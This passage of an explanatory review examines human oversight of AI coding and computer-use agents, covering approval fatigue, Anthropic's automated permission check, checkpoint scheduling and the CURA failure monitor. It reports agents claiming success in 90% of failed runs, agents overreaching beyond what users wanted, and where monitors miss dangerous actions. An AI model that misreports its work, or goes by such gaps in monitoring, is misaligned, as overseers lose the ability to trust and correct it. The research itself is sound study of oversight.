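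A prompt can also come at the wrong decision. Operator asked before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but it chose among several acceptable options without consulting the user, which frustrated participants in the study by Tang and colleagues. The charity's equivalent would be a prompt before step 6 that reads "Send 7,700 emails?" The overseer could still prevent the harm at that point, but would have to remember that the old database held 8,000 records to see a problem.

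### Approval fatigue

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check, rather than the user, the default reviewer of Claude Code's actions on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains the change, reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March. The March article attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time.

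Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one allowing anything run through Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

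The automated check is a second language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't affect its decision. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

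To compare this check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew that the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did not run anything dangerous.) Testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures also imply how far the two overlapped:

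| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding their refusals to the check's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the check missed were therefore probably harder for people to recognise too.

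Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people; it suggests fatigue but does not establish it. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the command at random. If its position depended on how fast people worked, those who saw it after 50 or more prompts may have been hasty from the start.

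Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of prompts and then gets worse:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action, n is the number of prompts reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. After 10 prompts, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is still certain to catch a dangerous action. The chance falls to 60% after 45 prompts and to 20% after 65, where it stays. Prompts about harmless actions use up the capacity, so asking for approval more often can let more harm through. Turan assumed the shape of this curve and ran simulations with it, but did not measure any reviewers.

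In the model, the reviewer makes no mistakes at first, but Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue within the session could explain the later decline but not this poor start. The testers may have brought a habit of approving from their other work, or they may not have known what the commands would do. Showing fewer prompts might weaken the habit, but it would not teach reviewers what commands do.

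### Does approving each action work?

The 97% approval rate is only weak evidence that approving each action does not work, because a high rate would be expected if most actions are safe, as Anthropic says they probably are. In an earlier sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible. If one prompt in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of prompts, while a reviewer who refuses 3% at random approves 97% and catches almost none of the bad ones. The experiment is better evidence because its designers knew that the planted command was dangerous.

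Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, which is a reason for doubt, although an outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions. The test also favored the check, which is built to block obviously dangerous commands like the ones used. A different set of commands might narrow the gap of 75 percentage points, but only a very different set would close it. Anthropic has also published less favorable results, reporting in March that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Some of those actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so at least some people were reading their prompts.

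The testers were also not working on their own code, so a dangerous command threatened nothing they valued, and being paid to complete a session gave them a reason to keep it moving. Developers might be more careful with their own projects. But many real users have switched off most of their approval prompts, which means that the typical user is not weighing every command. This doesn't prove carelessness, since someone may reasonably switch prompts off in a project with nothing valuable to lose.

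Each tester saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, and people are worse at spotting rare targets. They seem to do better when they expect danger, as in the browser game that *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes. Players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. Over 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two-thirds of the dangerous commands. About 21% of players caught every one while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe ones. Wauters cautions that about 34% of the commands were dangerous and that players knew they were being tested. The players and commands also differed from Anthropic's, so the gap between two-thirds and Anthropic's 13.6% does not measure the effect of rarity alone.

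Using a single dangerous command makes Anthropic's experiment more realistic, because such commands are rare in real work. But the result applies to people working through a stream of routine prompts, who might do better if the software asked only about a few unusual actions. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment also can't show whether everyone catches about one in seven, or whether one person in seven catches nearly all of them. In the second case, an organisation could improve its oversight by choosing its reviewers carefully.

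A refusal also doesn't measure situation awareness. A tester could have understood the command and approved it because nothing was at stake, or refused it without understanding it. The vendor recorded only what Dissanayake and colleagues call effective oversight. A follow-up question would help show what testers had understood. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants dealt with 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached. At the end, they marked each action that had gone ahead as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Someone who allows an action and later marks it as unwanted probably missed something the first time.

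Protection, though, depends on the person's decision, because an approved command runs whether or not they understood it. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that routine prompts give little protection, but much weaker evidence about what people knew.

### Harm in real sessions

The objection that the testers had nothing at stake does not apply to Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Anthropic used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live business database. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions, the agent took an action that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly requested,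 compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 sessions with the check, the results would still be 6.3% and 2.4%, despite equal rates of serious harm. Users also chose their mode, and they may prefer manual approval for risky work, where an agent can do more damage regardless of who reviews its actions. Accounts that share their data may differ from those that don't, and the grading depended on a model's judgement.

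The comparison is also an imperfect test of human review. In manual mode, a broad permission rule lets commands run without a prompt, so people may never have seen some of the harmful actions. The automated check ignores the broadest of these rules, so it may have prevented more harm partly because it reviewed more actions. That is a reason to use the check, but it doesn't show that people fail to catch harmful actions when they review them.

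Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make agents safe, but notes that auto mode's check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The evidence favours the check over habitual clicking, but is much less informative about how it compares with careful review. In a March article, Anthropic likewise called the check "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

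The check would probably not have protected the charity's donors either. It lets agents edit files in the user's project folder without review, so it might have skipped the deletion, which the backup made reversible anyway. The emails could not be unsent, but the charity had asked for them.

### Approving plans

The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them more than with single commands. A plan comes up less often than a command, describes the work in ordinary language and can lead the reader to compare it with what they wanted. But users may reject a plan only because they want a different approach, so the 39% figure does not show that they found errors. It also does not show that they approved the right plans. In the experiment by He and colleagues, trust in a plan was almost unrelated to its quality.

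People may also adopt an agent's preferences without realising it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with a programming agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible, but the result suggests that a person can take part in every major decision and still add little independent judgement.

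*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of ways to involve people. The study tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants and agents working on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening once such an action was visible did not improve as much.

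The difference matters because the risk has two parts:

uncorrected problems = chance of a problematic action × chance that the person fails to correct it

Suppose a problematic action occurs in 40% of runs and people correct half of them, so 20% of runs end with an uncorrected problem. If approving plans reduces problematic actions to 20% of runs and people still correct half, then 10% of runs end with an uncorrected problem, even though people are no better at noticing problems. Plan approval that works this way makes safety depend less on the overseer's awareness during the run, but it may leave that awareness unchanged.

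In their qualitative analysis, Chen and colleagues found that intervening depended both on having the controls and on recognising that a risky moment called for human judgement. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The strategies differed most clearly in trust, and those differences varied with the context. With 48 people and four strategies, the study is better at separating the two parts of the risk than at ranking the strategies.

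Mittal and colleagues recommend a method between approving commands and approving the opening plan. They want to organise interfaces around the user's "mandate", meaning the user's expectations of how the agent will do the task. During a run, the software would group actions by goal and let the user intervene when the terms of the delegation change. The charity's overseer would then have seen "import every record" become "import one record per email address", which is easier to question than a command. But the software would have had to detect that change, and the agent never wrote down the new subgoal.

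### Watching and interrupting

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The same data have other explanations, and Anthropic lists several. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users may have approved each action only because that was the default setting at the time. The most experienced group were also heavy users, who may have preferred to work this way from the start. The analysis of approvals covered people who had signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

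People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. Even a correction shows only that the user noticed one thing. A rising interruption rate could therefore reflect better awareness, more ambitious tasks or less patience.

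Interviews suggest that people adjust how closely they watch. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched more closely when the risk was high and stepped back as their confidence grew. They did not always find the agent's displayed reasoning easy to use. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did not have to watch because they mostly delegated small tasks that they could review afterwards. Neither approach would have helped the charity much, because the migration did not look risky and reviewing the emails at the end would have been useless.

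Human involvement also appears to fall as tasks get harder. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Using data from agents that its customers had built, Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic's classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

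Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches 35% of the time and sought approval or confirmation before an action 11% of the time. These questions can reach an overseer who was not watching, but only if the agent recognises that it has a choice to offer, which the charity's agent did not.

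## Choosing when a person should check

An agent won't ask about a choice it doesn't recognise, so designers can't rely on the agent alone to decide when a person should check. They can schedule checks in advance, or have separate software alert the overseer when a run looks wrong. Both methods build on an older answer to the simpler question of what a program should do when it is unsure what its user wants.

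### Act, ask or do nothing

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed that such a program should choose the option with the highest expected utility. He built the rule into LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. From the text of a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. The expected utility of acting is

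p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

where each u is a value from 0 to 1 for how well that outcome suits the user. Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form. Suppose the charity's agent had applied the rule to the deletion, with these values:

| Option | The charity wants one record per email address | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the records | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
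| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

Deleting is then worth p, asking is worth 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8p. The agent should do nothing if p is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 80%, and delete if it is above 80%. These values depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. *LHAW* (2026), a set of tests with deliberately incomplete instructions, lists interruption, delay and lost trust as drawbacks of asking.

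The rule works only as well as the estimate of p. An agent that assumed the deletion was routine cleanup might estimate p at 95% and go ahead.

### Why a long run needs more than one decision

Even with accurate estimates, a rule that treats each step separately can let risk build up. If an agent is 95% sure of each of ten steps, every step clears the 80% threshold and the agent never asks. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

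The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left one piece of information out of an agent's instructions and supplied it partway through the run. On one set of tool-use tasks, when the agent didn't know what it was supposed to produce, at least one of three attempts succeeded 78% of the time if it learned this a tenth of the way through, 50% at three-tenths and 39% at seven-tenths, compared with 40% if it never learned it. Information about which data to use kept some of its value for longer, but supplying it nine-tenths of the way through gave a success rate of 25%, compared with 33% for never supplying it. These percentages come from at most 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that an overseer should settle the goal before anything else. For the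 charity, that means telling the agent, before it starts exporting records, that every donor must get a statement.

A question from one agent can also delay the answer to another. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that put their questions to the same person. An agent that lacks information can search for it, ask the person or get on with other parts of the task. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records and, if it is there, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that the next search succeeds falls from 30% to 21% after one failure and 14% after two.

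Wang and colleagues proved that scoring each agent's question separately cannot always give the best order, because the best order depends on all the questions waiting. They also found that it can be better for an agent to ask early if it has other work to do while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how much any two tasks would delay each other cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three simpler rules. In their model, the person's answers are always correct.

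### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

A checkpoint is a point in a run where the agent stops so the overseer can check the work so far. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where checkpoints should go to save the most time. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. One of the eight said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

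When something went wrong, participants usually did four things:

1. **Confirm:** look at the current state and decide whether it is right.
2. **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, go back and inspect the steps in order until they find the first error.
3. **Correct:** tell the agent what to do differently.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats that step and the ones after it.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. Suppose the overseer has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time needed from there to the end is

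T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- C is the time the overseer needs to confirm the state after step j.
- P(no error) is the chance that steps i + 1 to j are all right, which is the product of their individual chances of success.
- V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. It equals the smallest T(j, k) over all possible next checkpoints k, and is zero after the last step.
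- m is the step with the first error. The sum Σ covers every possibility from i + 1 to j.
- P(first error at m) is the chance that every step from i + 1 to m − 1 succeeds and step m fails.
- D is the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, one by one.
- F is the time to explain the correction.
- R is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.
- V(m − 1) appears because the overseer has now verified the steps before the error and continues from there.

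F doesn't affect where the checkpoints go, because someone has to correct each error no matter when they find it. Zhou and colleagues therefore leave F out when they calculate the schedule.

### Where the checkpoints fall in a five-step run

The worked example has five steps with success chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Dynamic programming solves the formula by finding the best choice near the end first and using it to work out the earlier ones.

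If the overseer has verified four steps, the only possible checkpoint is after step 5. Confirming takes one unit, and there is a 15% chance of an error, which takes one unit to inspect and one to redo. The overseer is then back where they started, so

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))

which gives V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85, or 1.53. With three steps verified, there are two options. A checkpoint after step 4 gives an expected time of 3.06 and one after step 5 gives 2.39, so the overseer should wait until step 5. Continuing back to the start gives the full schedule:

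| Steps verified so far | Best next checkpoint | Expected time to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 1 and 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 to 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 1 to 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

If nothing goes wrong, the overseer checks after steps 2 and 5. The second row applies only if the first check finds that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong. (Zhou and colleagues give the next checkpoints from starting points 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 3 and 5. This matches the table if a starting point means the next step to run.)

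The early checkpoint is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable, and an error in either would spoil everything after it. By the same formula, the best schedule takes 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These totals exclude the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule.

As agents become more reliable, saving time becomes a weaker reason to check their work partway through. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues calculated that the overseer should check after nearly every step if each step has a 70% chance of success, but only at the end if each has a 99% chance.

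### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people oversaw a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task both ways, with the error in the same place. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with only a final check. Participants spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing errors and waiting for the agent to redo steps. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

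The time saved by intermediate checks depended on where the error was. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. All of these paired comparisons contained an error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues used, about a third of runs would have no error, and intermediate checks would only slow those runs down. The average saving across all runs could therefore be smaller than 13.54%.

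Where the checks are placed may not matter much. In simulations, the calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random schedule, which used about the same number of checks. A designer who can't estimate the reliability of every step could still get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

### When a check misses the error

The formula assumes that a person who looks at a wrong result always notices the error. In the study of eight people, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. The later test used errors that a screenshot could reveal, such as the agent taking a tomato instead of an onion. Silent defects are harder to spot, and the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved only 39% of them.

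Missed errors leave many runs wrong without anyone knowing. In the ten-step run with a 95% chance of success at each step, about 40% of runs end with a wrong result. If the overseer catches 40% of those, the share of all runs that end in an unnoticed error is

(1 − 0.95¹⁰) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24

or about 24%. Raising each step's chance of success to 99% would cut this to about 6%, even if the overseer became no better at checking.

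Imperfect checks also reduce the time that checkpoints save. Suppose the agent makes an error at step 3 of a ten-step run, and each step takes a minute to redo. An overseer who finds the error at the end waits eight minutes while the agent redoes steps 3 to 10. An overseer who finds it at a checkpoint after step 5 waits only three minutes. The checkpoint therefore saves five minutes, but only if the overseer catches the error there.

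Now suppose each check has a 40% chance of revealing the error. With one check at the end, the average time spent redoing steps is 0.4 × 8, or 3.2 minutes. With the extra checkpoint, it is

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 8 = 3.12 minutes

The saving has shrunk to about five seconds, less than almost any check would take. A schedule designed only to save time would drop the extra checkpoint, although it raises the chance of catching the error from 40% to 64%. (The real gain would probably be smaller, because someone who reads "remove duplicates" as tidying at one check is likely to read it the same way at the next.)

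Counting only time also makes poor checking look efficient. With a single check at the end, the average time spent redoing work falls from 8 minutes to 3.2 when the check becomes less reliable, because people don't repair errors they haven't found.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The charity's agent could send a corrected batch of emails in a minute, so a formula based on time would treat a wrong mailing as a minor problem. The formula also always puts a checkpoint after the last step, which for the charity is after the emails have gone out. Irreversible harm therefore needs its own term:

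total cost = expected time + Σ P(uncaught error reaches step k) × H(k)

Here k stands for each step that cannot be undone, and H(k) is the harm an error would do there, in the same units as the time. Suppose 5% of the charity's runs reach step 6 with an error, and the charity considers a wrong mailing as bad as losing 1,200 minutes of staff time. Without a check before the emails, the expected harm is 60 minutes per run. A check that catches 40% of errors reduces the expected harm by 24 minutes, to 36, which justifies spending ten minutes on it. Because more than half of the harm would remain, the charity should also make the check more effective, for example by comparing the mailing list with the old database.

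Zhou and colleagues leave such costs to future work and suggest studying compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases. This rule is easier to apply than the formula because nobody has to quantify the harm. It also doesn't rely on the agent's confidence, which was probably high in the charity's case. But deciding what counts as irreversible takes judgement. For example, the charity's backup could undo the deletion's effects only until the emails went out.

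### Alarms instead of schedules

An overseer can check at fixed points, even when nothing is wrong, or only when an alarm signals that something looks wrong. An alarm saves attention if it is good at telling failures from successes, but the agent's own reports are a poor basis for such an alarm. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks, of which it failed to complete 71. In 64 of those failures (90%), it ended by claiming success. It never used the command for reporting failure. Its claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time, barely above its overall success rate of 80.3%.

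The agent often wrote about its difficulties while it was working. In one failed run, it wrote "I've been going in circles" and later reported that the task was done. Kumar and colleagues built a monitor, also called CURA, that looks for such phrases, as well as heavy use of text, unusual changes on the screen and other departures from the pattern of successful runs. It gives each step a score S for how unusual it looks and keeps a running total, W:

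W after this step = max(0, W before it + S − 0.5)

An odd step that scores 2.5 adds 2 to the total, and four ordinary steps that score zero cancel that increase. Nine such odd steps in a row bring the total from zero to 18. At one of the settings Kumar and colleagues tested, the alarm goes off at about 17, so it takes a run of odd steps, not just one, to trigger it.

A lower threshold catches more failures but interrupts more successful runs. Kumar and colleagues chose thresholds by setting a limit on the share of successful runs that could trigger the alarm. The counts below follow from their published rates:

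| Limit on false alarms | Failures detected (of 71) | False alarms (of 290 successes) | Share of alarms that are real | Median steps left when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 7 | 74% | 42 |
| 10% | 30 | 19 | 61% | 31 |
| 20% | 43 | 46 | 48% | 19 |

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the agent fails. At the middle setting, the monitor detected 42.3% of failures and gave a false alarm in 6.6% of successful runs. Suppose a better agent fails in 20 of 1,000 runs and those rates stay the same. The monitor would detect about eight failures and give about 65 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine would be real. An overseer who finds nothing wrong after eight of every nine alarms may stop taking them seriously.

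The alarm would still help the overseer decide which runs to check, because a run that triggered it would be about six times as likely to have failed as the average run. But 12 of the 20 failures would trigger no alarm, and an overseer who assumed that runs without an alarm had succeeded would miss all 12.

CURA works best on failures in which the agent visibly struggles. At the middle setting, it detected 61% of failures in tasks that used several programs, 22% in web browsing and none in tasks that used a media player or a document editor. The failures it missed tended to be short runs with little repetition that ended with the agent confidently claiming success. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style. CURA would probably also have missed the charity's deletion, because the agent hit one error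 and its first fix worked.

Simpler alarms may be nearly as good for some purposes. On new runs at the middle setting, CURA detected 41% of failures, compared with 34% for an alarm based only on how much text the agent produced. The false-alarm rate tripled when Kumar and colleagues gave the planning to a stronger model, so an organisation that changes models would have to set the threshold again.

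When an alarm went off, a stronger AI model stepped in to correct the agent, so the study doesn't show how people respond to these alarms. The model stepped in on 38 of 70 previously failed tasks, and 23 of the 70 then succeeded. Kumar and colleagues estimate that about 13 might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

### Interrupting people at natural breaks

A checkpoint or an alarm interrupts whatever the overseer is doing, and people handle interruptions better at some moments than at others. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, compared interrupting people at random moments with interrupting them at the boundaries between parts of a task where predicted mental workload was lowest or highest. People interrupted at the low-workload boundaries returned to their work faster and were less annoyed. The same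 researchers found in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007) that holding notifications until a break in the work reduced frustration.

Two studies found that programmers engaged more with unrequested help from AI assistants when it came between tasks. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, developers engaged with 52% of offers made just after they had committed their changes, which means saving a finished piece of work. They engaged with only 31% of offers made just after they had declined an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62%. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) also found that the boundaries between programming tasks were the best time to offer help. Programmers engaged with 73% of offers made after a change to several lines of code, compared with 53% of all offers. Offers made when a programmer finished a block of code worked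 badly, because this happened so often that the assistant interrupted too much.

These studies measured whether people accepted help with their own work, not whether they found errors in an agent's work. Someone who opens a checkpoint willingly may still approve it without reading it. But a person who is less rushed and less annoyed is more likely to check properly, and waiting for a break causes little delay if the agent can do other work in the meantime.

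How long a message can wait depends on what the agent will do next. The charity's agent could stop before step 6 and hold its question until the overseer finished a phone call, because a donor loses nothing if a statement arrives an hour late. If the agent were about to send the emails without stopping, a warning would have to interrupt the call.

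## What an overseer needs from interfaces, organisations and law

A warning that interrupts the overseer's phone call does little good if the overseer has no authority to stop the agent or knows too little about the donors to see the problem. Software companies and employers largely determine before a run begins whether the overseer has that authority and knowledge, and the European Union's AI Act requires both for some uses of AI.

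### Four kinds of oversight work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the same large technology company. The developers described four kinds of work. The interviews did not test what anyone knew during a run, so the last column of this table is an inference from Endsley's three levels.

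| Work | What developers did | Awareness it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Listed files the agent must never delete, wrote standing instructions about the project | Projection, since they had to foresee what could go wrong |
| Planning with the agent | Revised its plan, split the task into small pieces, wrote the crucial lines themselves | Comprehension and projection |
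| Monitoring the run | Glanced at actions and stated reasons | Perception |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests | Perception and comprehension of finished work |

Developers rarely monitored the agent live. Most never set out to read its reasoning, and they noticed trouble from rough signs such as an unusually long run. Spotting a problem did not always help. One developer found that a corrected agent "doesn't get back on track", and so had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

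Some developers spent a long time setting limits for the agent, while others kept the default settings. When planning, developers struggled to judge how much to spell out, because what is obvious to a colleague may not be obvious to an agent. They discussed reviewing the most. An agent asked to fix one thing might also change something else, so they had to check everything again. One developer read every line of code that would join a larger system, and another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

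The developers saved time on reviews with four shortcuts, and each would have failed in the donor run:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. The charity's original plan contained no deletion.
- They took passing tests as proof that the work was correct. The charity's count check passed.
- They skimmed. "Remove duplicates" looks routine at a glance.
- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. Few people at a charity know how databases match records.

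Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for the small tasks these developers delegated, where a good test may cover most of what can go wrong. But in a run of a hundred steps, a test at the end covers a much smaller share of the agent's choices.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argued that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions. Applied to the charity, they are:

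- **Epistemic access**, the ability to find out what matters. The overseer could see the deletion in the trace, but the names of both partners in each couple were in the old database.
- **Causal power**, the ability to change the outcome. The overseer could have stopped the emails, though hardly the deletion, which was over in an instant.
- **Self-control**, the ability to act independently and stay attentive. An overseer who is on the phone when the count check passes lacks it at the moment that matters.
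- **Fitting intentions**, a real aim of reducing the risk. A fundraiser who has promised to finish the migration by Friday has a reason to let it through.

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues adopt the same four conditions and add that overseers need time, resources and a clear role. The charity most obviously lacked time. Nothing made the agent wait between the count check and the emails, so even an overseer who met all four conditions might have been too late.

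These conditions come from philosophical argument, not experiments. They are open to the circular reasoning that critics found in "lost awareness", because after any failure an investigator can conclude that the overseer's access was not good enough. An organisation can avoid this by testing the conditions before it needs them. The charity could time how long the overseer takes to find 300 deleted records in a practice run, and check that the stop button works. Even then, as Langer and colleagues point out, deciding how much risk is acceptable requires a value judgement.

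Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, propose a similar list: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. They argue that companies building agents concentrate on intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Overseers can't use a pause button effectively unless they can tell when to pause the agent.

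Fieldwork in a biology laboratory shows why an overseer needs to see more than an agent's output. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the mistake only by tracing how the agent reached its answer, and they recognised it because they knew the proper method.

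### Three sets of remedies

To keep overseers alert and skilled, Mitchell and colleagues propose adding deliberate friction, choosing carefully which decisions need a person, measuring how well people oversee, training them, limiting their workload, and designing roles that reward scrutiny. Passi and Singh would place more of the burden on the companies that build and deploy agents. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) want the overseer to contribute mainly before the run, by writing down limits and priorities, and to revise them after each run.

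Few of these remedies have been through a test with people overseeing agents:

| Remedy | Proposed by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record your own view before seeing the agent's | Mitchell and colleagues | Related techniques can reduce overreliance when an AI gives advice, though users may dislike them |
| Plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them | Mitchell and colleagues | Anthropic's planted commands measured detection; they did not improve it |
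| Breaks and rotation | Mitchell and colleagues | Indirect: attention declines during long watches |
| Regular practice without AI | Mitchell and colleagues | Indirect: some skills seem to fade after people work with AI |
| Let users click on a result to see the steps behind it | Passi and Singh | A display with similar links saved some time but did not help people catch more errors |
| Rights to inspect records, and authority to halt a run | Passi and Singh | Proposal that draws on fieldwork |
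| Limits and escalation rules set before the run | Baum and colleagues | Philosophical proposal |

Mitchell and colleagues also label two of their ideas as new, and neither has direct evidence yet. One is to track whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

Planted errors are the most useful of these remedies for finding out whether oversight works, because the organisation knows the right answer. It needs to plant a fair number, since an overseer who catches 80% of errors would still miss a single planted one a fifth of the time. If overseers have to catch at least seven of ten, that same overseer would fail about 12% of the time, and one who catches 40% would pass about 5% of the time. The errors must also be harmless if the overseer approves them. Mitchell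 and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance.

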